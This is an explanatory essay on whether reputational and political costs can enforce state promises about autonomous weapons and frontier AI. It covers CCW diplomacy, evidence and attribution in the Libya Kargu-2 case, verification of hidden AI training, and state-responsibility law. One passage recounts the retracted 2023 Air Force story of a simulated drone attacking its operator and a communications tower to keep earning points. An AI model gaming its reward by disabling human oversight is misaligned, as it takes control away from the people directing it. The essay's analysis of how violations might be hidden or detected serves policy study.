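# Can political and reputational costs enforce AI commitments when autonomous systems break them?

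## What states have promised about AI, and what a broken promise could cost them

Governments have been making public promises about AI for several years. In some, they promise that a person will stay in control of weapons, or that attacks will respect the laws of war whatever software is involved. In others, which concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), they mostly promise to study the risks together. A commitment is a state's public promise about how it will build or use AI, whether or not it is legally binding. A breach is conduct that does not conform to a commitment.

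Few of these commitments provide for inspectors to look for breaches or a court to rule on them, so enforcement is mostly left to political pressure. Voters can turn against a government that breaks its word, and other governments can stop trusting it or punish it. Whether such pressure is enough to hold a state to a promise is an old question about international agreements, and autonomous systems make it harder to answer. Once activated, these machines choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A government that relies on them can break a commitment through an act that no official ordered, and it can use the lack of an order as an excuse.

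### Which machines the promises are about

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, after activation, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the people who use such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control falls outside the definition. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, as an explainer by the Turkish news channel Anews notes; sensor readings and a preset target profile can be enough to select and attack a target.

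A rule about autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a person to approve, though the difference can look small in practice. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) describes the destruction of a school in Minab, Iran, by a Tomahawk missile on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The paper cites a Military Times investigation that traced the likely cause to stale data in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that still listed the school as a military compound. If that account is right, people accepted a target that the software had got wrong, and even a total ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike.

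Diplomats have also argued over the definition. In December 2025, a group of governmental experts that meets at the UN in Geneva circulated a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), about systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The ICRC's definition requires only selection and the use of force. If a human operator identifies the target and the machine does the rest, a government could try to argue that its weapon falls outside the draft's definition. The experts have since replaced that draft, but any later text will be open to the same sort of argument.

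### From binding law to summit declarations

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, bind states whatever weapon they use, so they already cover autonomous ones. A party to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to an automatic transcript the UN published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and said that human control was important for compliance but that each state should decide what form it takes.

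That last clause weakens the promise considerably, because a state that sets its own standard of human control can hardly fall short of it. Anyone who accuses the state of a breach must first win an argument about what the standard is. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and wanted a treaty partly to end them.

No such treaty exists. The obvious place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014, but they work by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have used this power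 most. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a binding treaty on AI in general, opened for signature in September 2024, but it does not cover national defence.

Political declarations create no legal duty for the governments that sign them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states pledged to use military AI in line with humanitarian law, to test it, to train its operators, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month. About sixty states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish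 city of A Coruña in February 2026, fewer than half of the governments present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is unusually clear, but it is almost impossible for outsiders to check because the evidence is held by two of the most secretive organisations in the world.

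The declarations on frontier AI are the weakest of all, because they contain so little that a state could fail to do. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models might cause serious harm, and resolved to cooperate in identifying the risks. The United States and China both signed. By the Paris summit of February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom would not sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. (AI companies have made more specific promises at some of these meetings, but those are promises by firms and not by states.)

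States have also voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, but these are recommendations, and a vote for one records where a government stood that day. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved such a resolution every autumn since 2023. Support has hardly changed, with 164, 161, 156 and then 163 votes in favour. (In 2025 the full Assembly voted a few weeks after the committee, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 in favour and six against.) Over the same period, supporters began asking for more. In 2023 they wanted the Secretary-General to collect opinions and write a report. By 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), they wanted the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In October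 2026 they asked for negotiations on the instrument.

The American vote changed too. The United Nations summary of the 2023 vote lists five states against and eight abstaining, and the United States is in neither group. Three years later it voted no, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, as AFP reported in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The United States also supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. Its delegation objected that the text might lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A vote isn't a promise, so neither change broke one, but both show how quickly the stated positions on AI that others might hold a government to can change.

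### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the best opportunity so far to get firmer commitments. In 2023, CCW members had asked the group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the experts agreed on a text that the conference could work from.

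Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the elements characterise the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies and require human judgement and control. They also include measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the consensus but was unhappy that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped to reach agreement.

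The main dispute was over what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, wanted states to finish a protocol within a year. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument. China had abstained in the October vote, and says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called this a calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

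The talks ended after four on Saturday morning with a new mandate for the experts. In 2027 and 2028 they are to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they are to recommend what legal form it should take. A binding protocol remains possible. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the conference did not review the convention, although that is the purpose of a review conference.

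Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that the path to binding rules was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, in a statement that Anews carried, reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations in the First Committee in October. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

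Support for binding rules was broad both at the UN in October and at the CCW in Geneva. The 163 supporters in October made up roughly 84% of the UN's 193 members. Reuters put the number in Geneva at around 100, or roughly 78% of the CCW's 128 members. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in both places, and because the CCW decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block the rules in Geneva.

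No state can break a treaty on autonomous weapons until 2028 at the earliest, because none will exist before then. A government can still breach humanitarian law or go back on a declaration it endorsed. The content of a future instrument matters as much here as its legal status. The ICRC (2026) wants it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, a ban the experts' draft lacked. Outsiders could judge with some confidence whether a particular strike broke such a rule. A duty to exercise appropriate human judgement would leave a government far more room to claim that it had complied.

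### How much arms control runs without inspectors

Weak oversight is nothing peculiar to AI. Wan and colleagues, who did their work at a research workshop at Uppsala University in Sweden, went through 128 arms control agreements that states concluded between 1817 and 2021. (That the CCW also has 128 parties is a coincidence.) They sorted the agreements by how anyone would find out about a violation:

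- Verified compliance, where an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. The International Atomic Energy Agency is their example.
- Demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation, where a party can raise a concern but no binding mechanism follows.
- No oversight of any kind.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. New agreements with independent verification have also become rarer. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

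These numbers warrant some caution because they come from a blog post that grew out of a two-day event, and the post does not explain how the team decided borderline cases. Its heading attributes the 40% to "all regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, and several agreements may deal with one weapon. The post also lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s as part of an infrastructure of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked those limits mostly with their own satellites. These problems do not cast doubt on the broader finding that states have often signed arms control agreements that nobody could check.

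The figure measures oversight, not compliance, so it doesn't show whether states kept their promises. It is equally consistent with unmonitored promises being worthless and with states keeping many of them for other reasons. Wan and colleagues lean towards pessimism about the agreements themselves, which they call fragile, but they are hopeful about norms. Their example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2007, a coalition of frustrated governments moved negotiations on these weapons out of the CCW, gave themselves two years and allowed voting, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty. Wan and colleagues write that it "has imposed real reputational costs on users".

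The post does not measure what states lose when they break a promise. It reports that Russia and Ukraine have both openly used cluster munitions, but neither country has joined the convention banning them, so neither broke a promise by doing so. If they suffered consequences, it was for violating a norm that others hold. The reputation that matters for commitments is what others infer from a state's record about how likely it is to keep its promises, and the cluster munitions case provides little evidence about that.

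### From a breach to a penalty

Take a government that has promised to keep its weapons under human control, and suppose that one of them does something the promise rules out. For this to cost the government anything, a number of conditions have to hold:

1. The rule is clear enough for people to agree that the conduct broke it.
2. Evidence of the conduct comes out.
3. Someone connects the conduct to the state.
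4. People who can hurt the government hold it at fault.
5. They punish it, and the punishment outweighs what the government gained.

Writers use the word "attribution" for several different judgements. Factual attribution establishes from evidence what a system did, in what mode, and who operated it. If a drone hits a clinic near a front line, for example, investigators might recover the wreckage, establish that the drone was flying in autonomous mode, and trace the launch to a particular unit. Legal attribution determines whether the conduct counts as the act of a state under international law. This is easy if the unit belongs to the national army, but may take years if it is a militia with foreign backing. Public blame is citizens' judgement about who is at fault, whatever the law says. They may blame the defence minister or the firm that wrote the software, or decide that the strike was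 an accident.

Investigators may be certain about the drone's role while lawyers still dispute whether the militia's conduct is legally attributable to the state. A state may also have failed in due diligence even if the conduct is not attributable to it. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory or from actors under its jurisdiction.

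Evidence looks like the hardest condition to meet with these weapons. In August 2026, experts told reporters that there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November, AFP wrote that Russia had "reportedly" used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect in Ukraine. Both statements may well be true. Public information often does not show how far a person was involved in an attack, and the damage can look the same whether or not the drone had a pilot.

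A leader who goes back on a public promise or threat may lose approval or support at home, which is called an audience cost. The government may also lose some of its citizens' trust, meaning their belief that it is competent, honest and acts in their interest. Abroad, it may face a worse reputation, sanctions, or rivals who no longer feel bound by the same promise.

A little arithmetic shows why the sequence is demanding. Let *G* be what the government gains from the breach and *C* what it loses if punishment comes. Let *e* be the probability that evidence emerges, *a* the probability that someone then ties the conduct to the state, and *b* the probability that the people who matter then blame the government and act on it. The prospect of punishment outweighs the gain only if

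*e* × *a* × *b* × *C* > *G*.

If each probability is 0.7, a fairly generous figure invented for illustration, their product is about 0.34, so the punishment has to be nearly three times as large as the gain. If the chance of evidence drops to 0.2 and the others stay the same, the punishment has to be about ten times as large. An unclear rule also lowers *a* and *b*, because a government can then admit the facts but deny the breach.

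The formula simplifies real cases, in which people sometimes blame a government before any evidence is in and other states may act on suspicion. It also assumes that a government weighs a breach and decides whether to go ahead, but with an autonomous weapon there may have been no such decision. The prospect of punishment can't deter a malfunction. It can only influence the people who decide beforehand how long to test a system, where to deploy it and how much freedom to give it, and they will take it seriously only if they expect the government to be punished for what the machine does later.

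## Establishing what a system did and who operated it

Suppose that the army suspected of the clinic strike in the earlier example admits nothing. Investigators then have four questions to answer:

1. What happened?
2. Whose system was it?
3. Was it choosing its own targets at the time?
4. Did anyone intend the result?

Whether a promise to keep weapons under human control was broken depends mostly on whether the machine was selecting its own targets, which is usually the hardest of the four questions to answer.

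### What wreckage and paperwork can show

Video, satellite images and witnesses often establish what happened, but they can leave large gaps. In June 2020, explosions killed 17 civilians in or near their homes in Qasr Bin Ghashir, a Libyan town south of Tripoli. A UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya obtained images that clearly showed a heavy bombardment but were too coarse to identify the munitions or their origin (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*).

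Investigators trace a weapon by looking for distinctive parts and serial numbers in the debris and comparing them with export records. Lee's *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find* reports that in 2019 the UN's experts on Libya identified a Chinese-made Blue Arrow missile from photographs of debris. Only China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates used that missile, according to Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*, so there were few possible suppliers. The experts asked China about the supplier, but they still could not say who had fired the missile. It might have been the forces of Khalifa Haftar, the commander then attacking Tripoli, or a foreign state helping him. Serial numbers have the same limitation, because they can lead investigators to a factory and perhaps a first buyer, but the weapon may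 have changed hands since then.

### Why autonomy leaves so little trace

Many drones can either be flown by a person or find a target themselves, and the two modes look the same from the ground. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn made this point about one Turkish model in an analysis by The Verge, reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC. He said autonomy is "a matter of programming". Wreckage may not help much either. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that even examining a weapon's insides won't always show what it can do.

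Radio signals are better evidence. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that without equipment to intercept a drone's radio link, nobody could credibly claim that it was flying autonomously. A recording of steering commands up to the moment of impact shows that a person was flying. Failing to detect a signal is weaker evidence that the drone was autonomous, because the listener may have missed it. Soldiers in Ukraine also fly some drones by hand through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal.

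The best evidence would be the software log, if it recorded which mode the drone was in and whether anyone confirmed the target. But the army that launched the drone holds the log at the control station, and the explosion may have destroyed any copy on board. Uncertainty can therefore persist even about well-known weapons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller lists Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher among drones with a fully autonomous mode, but adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether either side has used that mode, since a person normally supervises the mission.

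Heller argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only carries out the targeting rules humans gave it. If so, whether an attack was intended depends on the people behind it, and investigators need to know what the rules were, what the commander ordered and what earlier tests had shown. Lawful rules can still produce a bad result. Kallenborn says that image recognition is brittle enough to classify a child as a soldier, so a drone programmed to target soldiers might still hit a child. Whether that counts as an accident depends partly on whether the people who deployed the drone knew how often it made such mistakes. Decision-support software raises the same difficulty, as with the stale data behind the Minab school strike.

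### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation involving an autonomous weapon comes from the same UN report on Libya and concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In 2020 Turkey was supporting the UN-recognised government in Tripoli against Haftar, despite a UN arms embargo.

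Majumdar Roy Choudhury and her colleagues on the Panel covered the matter in only a few sentences of the main text of their 548-page report and referred readers to an annex on the drone. They wrote that after the Tripoli government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or" by autonomous weapons like the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target). The autonomous systems, they wrote, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

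The "or" in these sentences leaves open which kind of drone made any particular attack. A weapon that does not require a connection may still have had one. The passage gives no place, exact date or death toll for a Kargu-2 strike. According to a footnote, this part of the report draws on confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank papers, social media and the Panel's own analysis. A reader can't tell whether any of the military sources knew what mode the drones were in.

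In the next paragraph, the Panel said that armed drones and autonomous weapons continually harassed Haftar's units as they retreated, and it mentioned "significant casualties". That phrase comes right after a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and seems to refer to those systems, although The Verge took it to mean his forces.

The report is dated 8 March 2021, and the press took it up in late May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) hedged in its headline and said it was unclear whether anyone had died. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the Panel had not reported any casualties. The public radio station WRVO (2021) carried a story that such a weapon had "made its wartime debut", with the same caveat in the next sentence. Other outlets were less careful. The EurAsian Times reproduces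 a Business Insider headline, which WikiLeaks had shared, about a "rogue killer drone" that attacked a person "without being instructed to", although the Panel had written that people programmed the weapons to attack.

Nobody has publicly established that a Kargu-2 chose a human target in Libya or killed anyone there. Investigators found remnants of a Kargu-2, but Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that it was not clear who had deployed it. Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack, but Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could work autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to link any casualty to one weapon. In George Mason University's *Autonomous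 weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said the open question was whether an operator had switched on the autonomous mode against people.

Turkish officials denied it. İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the capability was technologically possible but that Turkish forces never attack a target they have not identified with complete certainty. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also quotes him as saying that humans control the navigation to the target. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can call off the attack, and that the drone uses autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. The two accounts of navigation are hard to reconcile, though the men may have meant different things by the word. Demir was also describing Turkish military procedures, but the Panel did not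 make clear whether a Turkish or a Libyan crew had launched the drones.

STM's sales material doesn't settle the matter either. The company advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate its product's autonomy to buyers and to play it down after an accusation. UNIDIR considers a contractor's marketing claims about AI roughly as credible as a malign actor's denials.

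The Panel was far more successful with the ships that carried Turkish weapons to Libya. The *Bana* left the Turkish port of Mersin on 24 January 2020 and gave Gabès in Tunisia as its destination. Its tracking signal disappeared on the morning of the 27th and returned on the evening of the 29th, when the ship was sailing away from Libya. Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues obtained a fuel receipt from Tripoli dated 29 January and the crew's photographs of a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun on board. Three crew members told the Italian authorities that Libyan and Turkish soldiers had supervised the unloading.

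The Panel could show in detail that Turkey had broken the embargo because a ship that does so leaves traces with many people its government does not control, including fuel suppliers, foreign sailors and satellite companies. If Turkey had promised to have a person approve every strike, nobody could have checked that promise with the same evidence, because a drone's operating mode may be known only to its crew.

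### A drone attack that never happened

Weak evidence can also make an innocent government look guilty. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an American drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He said the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences and attacked its operator, who could forbid strikes and so keep it from earning points. When its trainers told it not to attack the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

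News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation, and Hamilton explained he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood (2023) writes in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the retraction came a day later and that critics of autonomous weapons kept using the story to argue for new law. Their case for a treaty may be sound, but an invented incident isn't evidence for it.

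People outside the Air Force could not inspect its simulations, so they could check neither the story nor the denial. The denial is believable mainly because the man who told the story withdrew it and nobody else claimed to have seen the test. Turkey's denial has no such support, since the Panel never withdrew its account.

The false story probably cost the Air Force little beyond embarrassment. If such accusations did bring real punishment, however, they would weaken the incentive to keep promises. Let *p* be the probability of punishment after a breach, which came to about 0.34 in the earlier example, and *f* the probability of the same punishment for a government that has kept its word. Good behaviour now has an expected cost too, so the threat of punishment works only if

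(*p* − *f*) × *C* > *G*,

where *C* is the cost of the punishment and *G* the gain from the breach, as before. If *f* is 0.1, the punishment has to be a little over four times as large as the gain, where previously nearly three times was enough.

### Detecting a hidden AI project

A breach of an agreement on frontier AI would give outsiders more to notice than a drone's software setting does, because developing a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and staff. Researchers are designing ways to check for such breaches, but states have not yet agreed on limits that would require these checks, and may never do so.

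Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, divide the work in two. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims, for example that the model it submitted for safety tests is the one it deployed. They also have to check that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Six methods could contribute:

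- Security features built into the chips could keep a record of what each chip ran. They could leave the smallest margin of error, but only if both sides trust the chip's supplier.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure, say, power use, and inspectors could check whether the declared work accounts for it.
- Whistleblower programmes could give staff a safe way to report violations.
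- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could spy.

Baker and colleagues think that each of these methods, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. They base this on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and they acknowledge that much of the hardware has yet to be built or tested. Until research advances, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Whistleblowing and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

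Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

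Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do a kind of bookkeeping. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors confirm 6.9 million of those hours, perhaps by re-running samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. The remaining 300,000 would keep the whole centre busy for only 30 hours. But if twenty such centres each had the same gap, over six months the missing hours would add up to the full-time work of more than 8,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so small gaps at many sites could hide a serious violation. (The numbers are invented, and training spread over twenty sites would be less efficient.)

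### A company's breach or its government's

If inspectors find a forbidden training run in a private company's building, the government might say that the company deceived it. The chip records may show which code ran and for how long, but not whether a minister approved the run.

Scher and Thiergart mostly avoid this problem by assuming that governments will play a major role in future AI projects. That assumption is sensible when designing checks against the most capable violators, but private companies build most of today's leading models. To link a company's breach to its government, investigators would need other kinds of evidence, such as contracts, unusual access to electricity, or warnings that officials ignored. Most of it would be in the company's and the government's own files. Even that evidence might be ambiguous, because a government can have innocent reasons to fund an AI company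 or buy from it, and can also enable a violation by deliberately not asking questions.

Staff are probably the best source on who asked for a project. An executive may know, though an engineer may honestly believe that it was the company's own idea. Foreign intelligence services might intercept the instructions, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such evidence harder to verify. A rival government could be certain and still unable to publish its proof without exposing how it was obtained. It could act on that knowledge itself, but voters and other countries would have to take its word.

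### Logs, joint investigations and secrecy

One remedy for the missing evidence is a log that its owner can't secretly rewrite. Each time a weapon changes mode or an operator confirms a target, the software adds an entry and computes a short code, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ).

Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the army deposits the latest hash with a neutral body each day, it cannot later alter the record undetected, and the neutral body learns nothing about what the entries contain. After a disputed strike, the army could reveal the relevant entries and investigators could check them against the deposited hash.

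This protects a record only after someone has deposited it. A dishonest army could still program the software to write false entries, or use a drone that keeps no log. A drone that works without a radio link also has no easy way to send back its last entries before it explodes. So the method would mostly help a government that had kept its promise and wanted to prove it. That would still be useful, because other governments currently can't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one.

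Even an honest government may not want to share the log, because the entries could reveal what the sensors can detect and how the software recognises a target. An enemy could then disguise its vehicles. AI developers fear the theft of their models and code. To address this, Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on a chip that would run only tests approved by both sides and keep the model hidden, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

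Political punishment can also increase secrecy. Wood, who defends the development of these weapons, argues that if every failure in testing leads to calls to abandon a weapon, developers will learn to hide their failures. His point is about tests, not strikes, but the same incentive applies to logs, because a government that expects to be punished more severely for a recorded breach has less reason to keep good records.

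In a joint investigation, experts from several countries or a neutral body would examine the wreckage and logs and interview the crew. Their findings would be more credible than an accusation by an enemy, but the investigators would need the accused state to let them in. The Libya Panel had a Security Council mandate and still got little help. Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates either didn't answer its questions about arms shipments or answered without detail.

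The Panel could at least treat that silence as a violation, because a Security Council resolution required states to cooperate. Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues found all three in repeated non-compliance with the resolution, separately from their findings about the weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could similarly make a refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right or treat it as a sign of a worse one. A commitment on autonomous weapons could oblige a state to open its logs after a disputed strike. Outsiders could then see a refusal without knowing what mode the drone had been in. However, the finding against Turkey did not produce the missing documents, and governments with military secrets to protect would be reluctant to accept such a duty.

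## When international law treats a machine's act as the act of a state

Suppose the army suspected of the clinic strike opens its logs, and they show that the drone selected the clinic by itself. Its government could then argue that no soldier decided to attack the clinic, so the state did not attack it. The lawyers who have examined this argument most closely reject it, though they disagree about why. The government could instead accept that the strike was its own act but deny that the strike broke any rule, and that defence is often harder to defeat.

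### What makes an act wrongful

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on the responsibility of states. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when two conditions hold:

1. Some conduct is attributable to the state under international law.
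2. That conduct breaches an international obligation of the state.

A responsible state has to stop what it is doing, make reparation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't do it again. Boutin (2022) points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can be responsible even if nobody suffers damage. Nobody has to prove that the state meant harm either, unless the rule it broke requires intent. That exception matters a great deal for weapons that misidentify their targets.

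Article 2 requires the breach of a legal obligation, so a government that ignores its non-binding pledges under the Political Declaration on military AI commits no wrongful act under that article, however clear the evidence. For autonomous weapons, the Articles currently apply mostly to breaches of humanitarian law.

### Soldiers and their orders

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. An organ includes any person or body with that status in the state's own law, so armies clearly qualify. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the article to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces and finds nothing to argue about. (Other articles cover militias and private companies, and there the link to the state can be much weaker.)

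Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's own "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". If a lieutenant launches a drone outside the zone that headquarters allowed, the launch is still an act of the state.

The rule for armies may be even stricter. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) reports that some commentators think this covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier was acting privately or for the state.

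All these provisions concern people, and the Articles do not mention machines. A drone that picks its own target is not equivalent to a lieutenant who disobeys orders. Scholars disagree about whether any of the drone's behaviour needs to be attributed to the state separately from the conduct of the soldiers who launched it.

### The weapon as a tool

Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, thinks that nothing does. Her argument has four steps:

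1. However unpredictable an autonomous weapon is, it is a means of warfare that somebody uses.
2. The people who direct or launch an attack carry out that attack. If the weapon then strikes civilians, that is a circumstance of their attack and not a further act by the machine.
3. Soldiers are organs of the state, so their attack is the state's attack.
4. It makes no difference whether the soldiers caused the unlawful result, so long as they were performing a function of the state.

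A state is therefore responsible for every "unintended engagement", the Pentagon's term for a weapon striking a target that its operator did not intend to hit.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Gaeta bases it on the work of Roberto Ago, whose reports to the Commission shaped the rules on attribution. A state is a legal person with no body, so it cannot physically act. Ago concluded that an act belongs to a state because a legal rule assigns it to the state, and that this has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". If he was right, a government cannot avoid attribution merely by showing that the software broke the causal chain between its soldiers and the victims.

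Gaeta also considers how the rules on attacks are worded. Under the law of the sea, a state must require a ship's master to rescue people in distress, and lawyers have begun to debate whether that duty applies to a ship with no master on board. The prohibition on attacking civilians does not raise that question, because it binds the parties to the conflict directly, whatever weapon they use.

Boutin, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, also concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, but she thinks causes matter. In her view, attribution requires human conduct that caused the breach or contributed to it. She looks for that conduct in four kinds of system:

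- With an image-recognition aid, where the operator can also see the scene directly, the operator's own conduct is enough.
- With an air-defence system that fires automatically, the operator has little time to intervene and knows little about the situation. The conduct that counts is that of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
- With decision-support software, the operator formally decides but may be unable to judge the recommendation. The relevant conduct may then be that of the officials or commanders who adopted the software.
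- With a future AI that is independent and perhaps even sentient, the link to any human might be too weak. Lawyers could then treat the AI as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, which would bring in Article 8.

She is uneasy about that last solution because it implies that machines could have moral agency or legal personality, and she would rather preserve the role of humans.

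Gaeta objects that if the decision to deploy is enough for an air-defence system, it should be enough for a more independent weapon too. And if causation is broad enough to cover every decision to deploy, requiring it adds nothing. This is a strong objection to Boutin's theory, but it has little practical effect. Gaeta takes the fourth kind to be any intelligent weapon whose operator can't intervene, whereas Boutin was speculating about something close to an artificial person. For the weapons armies have now, both agree that the state is responsible.

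Gaeta and Boutin differ more on what an accuser has to prove. On Gaeta's account, an accuser only has to show that a soldier launched the attack, while on Boutin's they may have to find out who approved the system and how. In the Minab school strike, for example, the officer who accepted the target might matter less than whoever decided to rely on the Maven software. Ministries usually hold the records of such decisions, so Boutin's test would give a secretive government more protection.

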